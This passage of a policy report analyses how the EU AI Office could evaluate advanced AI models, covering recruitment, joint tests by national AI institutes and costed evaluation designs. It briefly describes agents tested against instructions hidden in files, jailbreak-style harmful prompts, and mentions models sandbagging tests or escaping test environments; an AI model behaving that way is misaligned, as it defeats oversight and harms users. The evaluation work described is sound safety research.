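The office has found it hard to recruit. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading technical staff at the big AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024,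 but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, who will support its work on testing and evaluating models.

Outside experts partly solve this problem, because the citizenship rule for staff does not apply to them. The Commission can appoint panel members from other countries and hire foreign organisations, but the EU then depends on people it does not employ and whom developers may also want to hire.

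Transformer puts the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the British institute started with. The comparison is rough, since the British figure was start-up money and the AI Office also has duties unrelated to evaluation. Still, the EU appears to have put less money into evaluation than Britain, which has no comparable law regulating these companies. The medicines and aviation agencies get most of their money from the companies they assess, but developers pay nothing for supervision under the AI Act, so the AI Office can grow only if the EU's budget allows it.

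### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the day the office sent them, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

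Some of the requests went to developers of advanced models and covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how the developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Regnier said the requests had already made companies disclose information but gave no details.

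No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known as of early December 2026, but the Commission could have begun one privately because the regulation's rules on evaluations do not require it to announce one. Mondaq describes an evaluation as a possible next step if the developers' answers are insufficient. ENISA obtained Mythos and GPT-6 Astra by agreement, so its tests of those models are not Article 92 evaluations.

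Four months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the EU's law on large online platforms in 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks the early proceedings still persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. An AI evaluation could have a similar effect even if it found nothing wrong, because developers would learn how much access the Commission expects. Until the Commission uses the power, nobody knows whether the AI Office can organise an evaluation or whether an American company would cooperate.

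### Outside evaluators and the capacity planned for 2027

Most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are based outside the EU. The Commission wants to change this by setting standards for evaluators and paying for a new European evaluator.

At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, and they asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the field they test and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Such a score would let the AI Office compare evaluators' reports without repeating the tests, and it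 could serve some of the same purposes for laboratories that test AI as accreditation does for those that test smart cards. But the office said its proposal may change, and a score based on qualifications cannot prove that a particular test was done well.

The Commission plans to fund an evaluation capacity through a special call and expects it to start work in 2027. It is meant to test what models can do and whether developers' safeguards work, and to warn the authorities about new risks. It must cover cybersecurity and may extend to other risks, such as biological ones. The action plan says it should build on expertise in the member states. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a separate platform to find out how useful AI is for defending networks.

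The new body will not be able to approve or certify models. The action plan states that the body "will not be a conformity assessment body" and will support compliance only through its evaluations. Developers will be able to choose it as one of their outside evaluators, but the plan does not require them to.

The body is also meant to support the AI Office's regulatory work, which could create a conflict of interest. If a developer hires the body to test a model before release, the body will be less independent when the Commission needs someone to check that developer. The Commission could avoid this by paying for all the body's evaluations, or by requiring separate teams for developers and for the AI Office. It should decide this before the call, because the choice affects which organisations would want to apply.

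### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which qualified outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period, with access to internal models, systems, documents and staff much like an employee's. The office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November.

Embedded evaluators could see things that a test of a finished model would miss. They could examine how the company uses unreleased models internally, read incident records and learn about new training methods before the company applies them. This would help address the gap lawmakers see in the Act's coverage of development, since several recent incidents happened during testing.

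The workshop will discuss what qualifications embedded evaluators need, how long they should stay and what they should be allowed to publish. One difficult question is when a developer may delay or remove parts of an evaluator's report, and whether the report should then include a note that something is missing. An embedded evaluator without the right to publish, or at least to inform the AI Office, could discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone.

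Independence is also difficult to maintain, because people who work beside a company's staff for months can come to share their assumptions, even if someone else pays them. The AI Office has asked about cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators, which should help. Outside evaluators would also start from a better position than Boeing's authorised engineers, who were company employees and faced pressure from their own managers. The AI Office would still need to keep the final judgement with people who do not work at the company, as EASA does when it sends experts to watch tests and audit manufacturers.

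It is unclear who would appoint embedded evaluators. Developers could accept them voluntarily, perhaps to satisfy the Code of Practice. The Commission can already demand employee-level access for an Article 92 evaluation, but that power covers a single evaluation with a defined purpose, so it would be an awkward basis for keeping evaluators there permanently.

### Member states' institutes and foreign partners

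Some member states have begun to build their own evaluation bodies. In early 2025, for instance, France linked existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency, to form a national AI institute, INESIA. The AI Act gives such institutes no role of their own. Under the Act, national authorities deal mainly with AI systems, and governments take part in decisions about models only through the AI Board.

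An institute can still contribute. Its staff can apply to join the scientific panel, because the rules exclude employees of developers but not of governments. The institute could also answer a call for experts, join the standing list if the Commission creates one, bid for a contract, or help run the capacity planned for 2027. In each case the Commission would decide whether to involve it, so a government that funds an institute has no guarantee that it will get work. A medicines authority, by contrast, can count on regular assessments if its teams are good.

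If an institute signed voluntary testing agreements with developers, like the British institute's, it might have to declare them as contractual relationships. The testing would give it experience, but the agreements could then count against it when the Commission chooses experts. The Commission could settle this by stating that an unpaid testing agreement between a developer and a public body does not affect the body's independence.

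The EU also wants to work with non-EU governments. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The Commission's summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), promises only to "continue working with like-minded partners" on these subjects. It names no partners and gives no budget or timetable.

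Britain would bring testing experience that the AI Office lacks, and the EU would bring a legal right to demand access to models, but combining the two would be harder than the speech implies. The Commission has a duty of confidentiality for any model it obtains under Article 92, and Article 78 allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities only under a suitable agreement. Britain's institute is not a regulator, so it is uncertain whether such an agreement could cover it. The Commission could instead appoint British specialists as experts for a particular evaluation, which would give them access to the model but put them under the Commission's instructions. Cooperation will probably begin with sharing test methods, which raises few of these problems.

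## What joint tests by national AI institutes have shown

National AI institutes have already tried shared testing. Ten members founded an international network of institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

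The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues searched for later ones up to October 2026 and found none, though the network has since issued a best-practice document.

| | October to November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, not named |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages, hacking |
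| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Others that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, AI Office |
| Contributed without running models | Not named | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, AI Office, United States | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

### One model and three sets of scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The GSM8K test consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

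| Institute | GSM8K, first result (% correct) | GSM8K, after joint checks | SQuAD 2.0 (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | Unchanged | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | Unchanged | 82.7 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked mathematics examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States had used the same examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the software that extracts the final answer from the text. If the limit cuts a model off in mid-calculation, or the software misses a correct answer, the model loses a mark for a problem it could solve. After the institutes corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British and American scores remained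 1.6 points apart, slightly more than their stated margins of error.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was wider because the teams had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because anyone had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team asked it to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 9.4 points more than the British. If a law had required extra safeguards above a score of 80, only the American result would have triggered them.

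For a dangerous ability, the highest score that a team reached fairly is usually the most informative, because a determined user will refine prompts too. The three institutes reported the range of results without choosing one as the best, and discussed writing down their methods before future tests. They had picked easy, familiar tests so that they could study the process, and teams' results could differ more on harder tests.

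### Translation and grading

The institutes agreed on a method before the second exercise, and Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. On average, 85.1 per cent of answers from one model were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent from the other. The share of acceptable answers was slightly lower in most other languages than in English.

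A third AI model graded every answer, and native speakers checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The usual reason was that the answer opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information, which the AI grader often accepted. The automated results had looked broadly similar across languages before this check, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). No institute could easily have hired native speakers of all ten languages by itself, so sharing the work helped.

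The human graders were sometimes inconsistent too. Some changed their verdict when they reread the same answer, and most languages had few reviewers to check one another.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One was meant to test whether a model would help someone misuse T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the copyright on his work expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, therefore considered the prompt invalid. Even a perfect translation would not have solved this, because the right answer depended on the country. The problem is smaller for the most serious risks, since helping someone build a biological weapon is harmful everywhere.

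Singapore repeated some tests in English and Japanese, judged the results consistent enough, and used a single run for each language. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, on slightly different computing set-ups. Only Singapore put the questions to the models in the other eight languages.

Britain led a separate part on hacking. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Members then studied the logs with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The network found that agreeing on prompts and tools at the start saved much of the time the institutes had spent reconciling results in 2024.

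Sharing one set-up is efficient, but it can hide errors, because everyone's scores will agree even when the set-up is wrong. In 2024 the institutes found the fault in Singapore's testing because two others had run the same test with their own code.

### How settings change the results for agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest test so far.

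Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each language. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, or finished a harmless one without falling for a trap such as an instruction hidden in a file. Across languages, the first model passed about 33 to 57 per cent of tasks and the second passed 14 to 35 per cent.

With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Some figures also conflict. The Canadian contributors put the first model's pass rate in English at 57.1 per cent, while the French contributors put it at 60 per cent. They may have treated unclear cases differently, since some annotators were more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to assess.

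Two AI graders were worse at grading agents than the single grader had been at grading written answers. One grader's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language, and they were usually too lenient. For instance, humans generally failed an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while some AI graders passed it because the harm was incomplete.

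A weak model can also look safe to a regulator that reads only its pass rate. Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that this was because the models were less able to follow instructions and use tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Britain led the hacking tests. The British institute, the AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They started from common settings and then changed one setting at a time.

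| What the institutes changed or examined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect: in one set of runs, Model E solved about 68 per cent of Intercode and 11 per cent of Cybench |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect overall |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | Little effect on success, but far more computing |
| Doubling the limit on text processed | Almost no extra successes |
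| Temperature (randomness of the model's choices) | Scores fell for Model E and barely changed for Model F |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

These results are more reassuring than those of 2024 because most settings had little effect on the score. But the choice of tasks affected it more than any setting did, so in a shared evaluation the people who write the method would influence the score more than the people who run it.

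Results also varied randomly between attempts. Given ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E had a mix of successes and failures on 39 tasks, and Model F on 45. Two laboratories that each tried every task once could therefore get different results from the same model with the same settings. Testers also have to choose whether to score the ten attempts separately or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The second method reflects the position of an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

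The effect of temperature shows how hard it is to specify a test completely. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent. Model F was probably steadier because its set-up also stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still run different tests. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings but to Model E in their detailed analysis, so a regulator who used only the list would have adjusted the wrong model.

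Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the practice computer could not download a file that was available in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of similar technical faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Stronger models might have worked around these faults, but they may have made both models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

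### Who ran the models

The institutes that led each exercise also ran its main tests and built most of the tools for analysing them. In 2025 some other members began to run models too. The AI Office only commented on results in the second exercise, but in the third it was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The office therefore had some practical experience of joint testing before its enforcement powers began.

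Adan and colleagues found no record of either Kenya's or Canada's institute running a model in any exercise. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks instead. Canada is much richer than Kenya, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred to contribute its language skills, and the published documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

This division of work may be enough for a government that only needs good translation and grading. A government that has to defend a decision in court would be in a weaker position, because it could not repeat the test if the developer challenged the result. Outsiders can repeat the general method but cannot check a particular score, because Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but not which scores belong to which, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs.

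### British and American tests before release

The network tested models that were already in use. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The American institute had signed voluntary agreements with both companies that August.

Unlike the network, the two institutes each ran their own tests on the same broad subjects, which included biology, hacking and software development. They published their findings together. Using separate tests gave wider coverage than either institute could have managed alone, but it revealed less about reproducibility, because when two teams use different tests, a difference in their scores may come from the tests, the teams or chance. Both institutes described the findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

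The institutes' agreements gave them early access to the models but no power to delay a release. The partnership also did not guarantee equal access, as the British institute found in 2026 with Mythos 5.1.

### Results that bound nobody

No regulator had to act on any of these results. The network said in 2025 that its second exercise did not indicate whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. Cooperation was easier because companies had no reason to contest scores and governments did not have to accept results they disliked. The exercises show that institutes can work together on methods, but they are weak evidence of how institutes would behave if a result could take a product off the market.

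The network's first two exercises also avoided the problem of access, because they used models that anyone could download. The members had no common right to demand an unreleased model, and the AI Office's right of access under the AI Act does not extend to its partners in the network.

The members also had no fixed way to settle disagreements. When the GSM8K scores differed, specialists from three institutes, who were already meeting every week, searched until they found the cause. That worked because the difference came from a fault. On SQuAD 2.0 the teams had made different but defensible choices, and they could leave the three scores unreconciled because nobody had to make a decision. Their closest thing to a rule was that a human verdict overrode an AI grader's, but this does not help when two institutes' human graders disagree.

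The medicines committee can vote when its two assessment teams disagree. AI institutes could vote on what a set of scores implies, but a vote is a poor way to decide which score is right. They would do better to agree on the tasks, settings and number of attempts in advance, then have a second institute repeat the most important tests with its own code. If the results still differed by more than an agreed margin, a third institute could rerun the tests while the first two compared their logs. Someone would also need the authority to decide what happens to the model in the meantime.

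## The three arrangements applied to the evaluation of one AI model

National institutes can test a model together without deciding anything. But if an evaluation can affect a product's release, there must be rules on who decides, how quickly, and what happens when evaluators disagree. The table compares how the three agencies' systems settle these questions for a new medicine, a new airliner and a passport chip.

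| | Medicines (EMA) | Aviation (EASA) | Cybersecurity (ENISA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | National experts in EMA's committees and working parties | EASA, with a list of requirements for each design | ENISA drafts, the Commission adopts |
| Testing | The company | The manufacturer, while EASA watches selected tests | An accredited laboratory |
| Reviewing | Two teams of national assessors, then the committee | EASA's experts and contracted national specialists, on selected evidence | A certification body |
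| Deciding | The Commission | EASA | A certification body, with a national authority in control at the "high" level |
| Paying | The company, through fees that EMA shares with national authorities | The manufacturer, through fees | The manufacturer, which pays the laboratory |
| Time taken | 421 days on average in 2025 | About eight years for the Airbus A380 | Varies with the product |
| Handling disagreement | A vote with published dissents, and new rapporteurs if the company contests the opinion | Every expert panel must be satisfied, and the company can appeal to a board | No certificate while an objection remains |
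| Keeping a product off the market | Yes | Yes | Only where a law requires a certificate |

### What is different about an AI model

An application for a medicine is a fixed set of documents, which EMA can send to 27 countries at once. A model that runs on its developer's servers is harder to share, because each team needs its own access, enough computing capacity and someone at the company to help when the connection fails. Teams can easily share the record of a test (the instructions, the model's answers and the scores). A package of these records would be the nearest equivalent of a medicines application, though it would cover only the tests that someone thought of running.

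Models also change after release. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards within days, so evaluators have to state which version and safeguards they examined. They also need a rule for which updates require a new evaluation, like EASA's rule for design changes.

The schedules in the table are far too long for models that developers replace every few months. Under the medicines limit of 210 days, the committee might give its opinion after most users had abandoned the model. Evaluators may learn the release date only a few weeks in advance.

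EMA can choose between competing teams because it can draw on thousands of experts. A European body might receive only one credible bid, or none, to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Evaluators would also have to restrict access to the most dangerous details in each report.

### An invented model and some assumptions

Suppose that a company based in an EU member state is about to release a new general-purpose model. The company's home country also funds one of the few capable AI institutes in the EU. Evaluators have to test for four risks, the ones that the Code of Practice singles out:

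- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN harm)
- a model acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop (loss of control)
- help with breaking into computers (cyber offence)
- influencing people on a large scale through deception or similar means (harmful manipulation)

The company has underestimated its model's hacking ability. The model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the instructions the company's testers wrote, but 60 per cent with better instructions. Everyone agreed beforehand that a score of 50 per cent would call for stronger safeguards. A gap of 20 points is large, but differences in instructions also caused two national institutes' scores on a simple reading test to differ by more than nine points in 2024.

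The staff numbers below are round guesses, so they are useful for comparing designs and useless for planning a budget. They rest on these assumptions:

- A team of four tests one risk, since few people are expert in two.
- A full evaluation of one risk takes a week to adapt the method, four weeks to test and a week to write up. That is 30 working days for four people, or 120 staff-days.
- Teams for different risks work at the same time, and their access works from the first day.
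- The count leaves out the developer's own tests, computing costs and the time of volunteers in human studies.

The four weeks of testing match the Code of Practice's usual minimum.

### Two institutes and a panel

In a design based on the medicines network, the AI Office appoints institutes from two countries. Each tests all four risks without seeing the other's results, which takes eight teams and 960 staff-days. A panel of 20 experts then reads both reports over two weeks and gives an opinion. If each member spends three days on it, the total is 1,020 staff-days, and the opinion arrives after 56 calendar days.

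One institute reports a hacking score of 42 and the other reports 60. The panel asks both for their logs, finds that one team wrote better instructions, and advises the Commission to require stronger safeguards. The panel discovers the developer's mistake because the two scores differ. If each team independently had a 70 per cent chance of finding the better instructions, at least one would find them 91 per cent of the time. Real teams read the same papers and use the same software, so the second team would raise the chance by less than 21 percentage points.

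If the cause of the difference had not been clear from the logs, a third institute could have rerun the hacking tests. That would have taken four people two weeks, adding 40 staff-days and bringing the total time to 70 days.

Institutes could instead review the developer's evidence without repeating its tests, as medicines assessors mostly do. If two people from each institute spent two weeks reading the developer's reports on each risk, the whole evaluation would take 28 days and 220 staff-days, including the panel's work. But both institutes would read the same score of 40 and would probably accept it.

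### The AI Office in the lead

In a design based on aviation, a lead team of five at the AI Office, made up of a manager and a specialist in each of four risks, runs the evaluation for four weeks. They spend the first week reading the developer's test reports and rating each test by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could cause. During the next two weeks, a team of four for each risk repeats the most important of the developer's tests and adds others that the office has chosen. Office staff do this for two risks, and national institutes under contract do it for the other two. The lead team reaches its conclusions in the last week.

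The evaluation takes 28 calendar days and 260 staff-days, 100 for the lead team and 160 for the testers. It requires relatively little work because it relies on the developer having done most of the testing properly.

If the office asks the hacking team to rerun the developer's test with the developer's instructions, the team will get 40 per cent again and appear to confirm the mistake. The team may reach 60 per cent and reveal the mistake if it writes its own instructions, though it has only two weeks to try. The office should reserve half of the testing time for its own tests, since EASA's own tests proved useful in its review of the 737 MAX. It should do this for every risk, including any that the developer has rated as low.

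The lead team and two test teams would occupy 13 people, about a third of the AI Office's safety unit. If two developers released models in the same month, the evaluations would take up most of the unit's time.

### A common method and accredited laboratories

ENISA's role suggests a third way of dividing the work. A central body writes a method for each risk, fixing the tasks, settings, number of attempts and thresholds. It then accredits laboratories, which may be national institutes or private companies, and one laboratory tests the model for each risk. Two reviewers from a national authority spend a week checking each laboratory's report.

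The laboratories skip the week of preparation because they already have a method. Four teams need 400 staff-days and the reviewers 40, so the evaluation takes 440 staff-days and 42 calendar days. Before any evaluation, the body has to write the method. Ten people working on it for a year would spend about 2,200 staff-days, and examining six laboratories at 30 staff-days each would add 180. A year is optimistic, since the first European cybersecurity scheme took longer.

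If the method prescribes the instructions for the hacking test, every accredited laboratory in Europe will report about 40 per cent, which is too low. If laboratories write their own instructions, one of them may reach 60 per cent, but regulators will find it harder to compare scores from different laboratories. The body could require one standard run for comparison and also give each laboratory a fixed number of days to try to raise the score by any fair means. The decision would be based on the higher score.

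### What the designs cost

| | Two institutes and a panel | AI Office in the lead | Accredited laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test teams | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Other people | Panel of 20 | Lead team of 5 | 8 reviewers |
| Staff-days for one model | 1,020 | 260 | 440 |
| Calendar days | 56 | 28 | 42 |
| Set-up before the first model | Little | Little | 2,380 staff-days over a year |
| Independent testing of each risk | In full, twice | Two weeks, once | In full, once |
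| Full-time staff for ten models a year | 46 | 12 | 20 |

The last row assumes 220 working days a year. The accredited laboratories need 580 fewer staff-days per model than two institutes, so the savings would cover their set-up time by the fifth model. They would always need more staff time than the AI Office's selective checks. If testing needed twice as many people, the three totals would rise to 1,660, 420 and 760 staff-days, and their ranking would not change.

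The full-time figures understate the staff a real system would need, because models are not released at even intervals and evaluators also need time for research. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in American industries. Its rough first estimate is that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Its definition of auditing also covers developers' security and internal governance.

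### Too few teams, and one from the developer's own country

The two-institute design needs two institutes that can each cover all four risks, and the EU may not have them. France's institute and the AI Office have run models in joint tests, but only on hacking and on tasks for AI agents. An institute can borrow specialists from other countries, as medicines rapporteurs do, if the missing skills exist somewhere in Europe. If they do not, a second team of beginners would increase the cost and provide little check on the first team's work.

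The other two designs need fewer people but carry the same risk in a form that is harder to see. If an office has only one competent team for a subject, nobody else there can catch that team's mistakes. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build expertise by auditing advanced models themselves, and any design in which the strongest institute does all the work would deny the others that experience. The medicines network gave its newer members generics to learn on, and newer institutes could learn on older or smaller AI models in the same way.

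In the invented case, one of the capable institutes belongs to the developer's home country. Its government may see the company as a national champion, and even an honest finding in the company's favour would look suspect. EMA appoints rapporteurs from two different countries, so at most one of them can share the company's nationality. A stricter rule could bar the home institute from leading any part of the evaluation. If only three institutes were capable, this rule would leave two to lead, with no third to settle a dispute. A sensible compromise would let the home institute, which may know the company's technology best, help with testing under another institute's direction.

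Members of the AI Act's scientific panel are not subject to such a rule, because the European Commission's regulation on the panel defines independence from developers in terms of employment and contracts.

Putting the AI Office in charge removes the national bias but exposes the evaluation to pressure on the Commission. Zenner and Koomen, who want to move enforcement out of the Commission, point out in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the power of large platforms, after American tariff threats in 2025. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced its digital laws incorrectly, but adds that a failure to act is hard to prove. An evaluator from a small country might be easier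 for its own government to influence, but a foreign government would gain less by threatening it.

A developer that chooses and pays an accredited laboratory in its own country can influence it through both the choice and the payment. The central body could remove both means of influence by assigning the laboratories and collecting the fees itself, which would add some administrative work.

### Findings that few people may see

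With two institutes and a panel, 28 people would see the CBRN results, eight of them testers and 20 panel members. The AI Office's design would involve up to nine people, and the design with a laboratory and its reviewers only six. An extra reader can catch an error but can also leak the results.

The obvious remedy is to let only members with security clearance read the restricted part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a related recommendation by Stein and colleagues that public auditors with clearance carry out critical-risk evaluations that require access to a model's inner workings. The regulation on Article 92 evaluations, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to check outside experts' information security before appointing them. Panel members must also follow the EU's rules on classified information.

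These rules protect secrets that governments have already shared, but they cannot make a government share its secrets. An institute that works with its country's intelligence services may know which steps in making a weapon real terrorists fail at, and may refuse to tell its partners. It could still design a test around that knowledge and share only the score and how confident it is in that score. The other countries would have to trust the result, so a second institute should test the same risk with unclassified tasks. If the two results were very different, the countries would at least have a reason to ask why.

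If the central body published its full method, including the tasks, developers could train models to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. It would have to publish the procedure and keep the tasks secret, so outsiders could not fully check its work.

### Speed and the missing approval stage

If the invented company planned to release its model in four weeks, only the AI Office's evaluation would finish in time. All three evaluations could start earlier, since the duty to notify the Commission can arise while a model is still in training, which usually takes months. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing system for advanced AI based on American approval of aircraft and medicines, suggests using those months to reduce delay. American aviation regulators settle the requirements and the plan for proving compliance before anyone tests an aircraft, and AI evaluators could do the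 same during training.

Moving the first week's preparation into the training period would cut the evaluation from 56 days to 49 under the two-institute design and from 28 to 21 under the AI Office's design. Evaluators could also practise on an early version of the model, but they would have to repeat some tests on the final one, since a model's abilities can change in the last weeks of training. A developer in a hurry could release the model to a limited group of users while the slower tests continued.

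A more serious objection is that evaluators of AI models have little leverage. A medicines company has to satisfy the assessors before it can sell, but the company in this example can release its model on the planned day without the evaluators' approval. With two institutes, the warning about hacking might reach the Commission a month after millions of people had started using the model.

The Act offers a partial substitute. According to Christoph, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with a developer before it orders any measures. If the developer promises steps to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The company could promise to add safeguards against hacking and to withhold the model's most powerful tools until a new test was complete. It has a reason to agree because the Commission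 may otherwise order it to restrict the model. But this pressure works only if the Commission has solid evidence before the release.

An approval stage would put the burden on the developer, as it does in medicines and aviation. Evaluators would first need reliable thresholds, because refusals would be easy to challenge if the same test gave one team 40 per cent and another 60. The EU would also be going much further than comparable jurisdictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty places it studied. Only two binding ones, in the AI Act and South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. Most evaluations were self-assessments. A developer facing compulsory approval only in the EU might release its models there last, and Europeans would then have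 to weigh the delay against the protection.

### One lead institute for each risk

A mixed design could keep part of the second check without running two full evaluations. The AI Office would secure access to the model, appoint a different lead institute for each risk and coordinate the work. Each lead would carry out a full evaluation. In the last week, while the lead wrote its report, four people from another institute would rerun the most important tests with their own code and instructions. A rapporteur and two contributors from the scientific panel would then spend a week reading the results together.

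| Work | Staff-days |
|---|---|
| Four lead teams, 120 each | 480 |
| Four checking teams, 20 each | 80 |
| Two coordinators at the AI Office for seven weeks | 70 |
| Three panel members for a week | 15 |
| Total | 645 |

The evaluation would take 49 calendar days and use 37 per cent fewer staff-days than two full evaluations, but about two and a half times as many as the AI Office's selective checks. If the lead's and the checking team's results differed by more than an agreed margin, a third institute could work on the disputed tests, which would add a week and 20 staff-days.

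Four institutes could fill all the roles, with each leading on one risk and checking another. Each would need about eight people and competence in two subjects, whereas the two-institute design needs 16 people and competence in all four subjects at each institute. The four-institute design seems more realistic for countries that have only begun to hire. The developer's home institute could not lead on any risk, so the institute that checks its usual risk would take over, since it would already know the tests. The same arrangement would help if an institute left the system, as Britain left the medicines network.

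In the invented case, the institute leading on cyber offence has four weeks to improve the model's instructions, so it has a good chance of reaching the score of 60 by itself. If it does not, the checking team has one more week to try. This is a weaker safeguard than a second full evaluation, but the checking team will not have spent a month on the first team's approach.

Dividing the work by risk can scatter information across groups, as happened with MCAS at the FAA. An AI model's skills can also combine in ways that four specialist teams would miss. For example, a model that is moderately good at both hacking and deceiving people may be very good at escaping from a test environment, which is a loss-of-control risk. The coordinators would need enough technical knowledge to notice such combinations and a few days to test them. The institute leading on loss of control should see the hacking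 logs before it finishes its evaluation.

A permanent lead would also gain great influence over what counts as dangerous in its subject. The AI Office could limit this by appointing each lead for only a few years and asking the checking institute to comment on the method as well as the results.

### Who has proposed such arrangements for AI

Proposals for a European AI agency predate the AI Act. SHERPA's *A European Agency for AI* (2020), from an EU-funded research project, proposed an agency with its own scientific committee and procedures that could follow those of existing EU agencies. During negotiations on the Act, the European Parliament's lead negotiators proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The alliance, a business association, supported the idea partly because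 it expected an agency to help small companies. Lawmakers instead created an AI Office inside the Commission. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues that a stronger EU body could still improve risk assessment and make policy more coherent.

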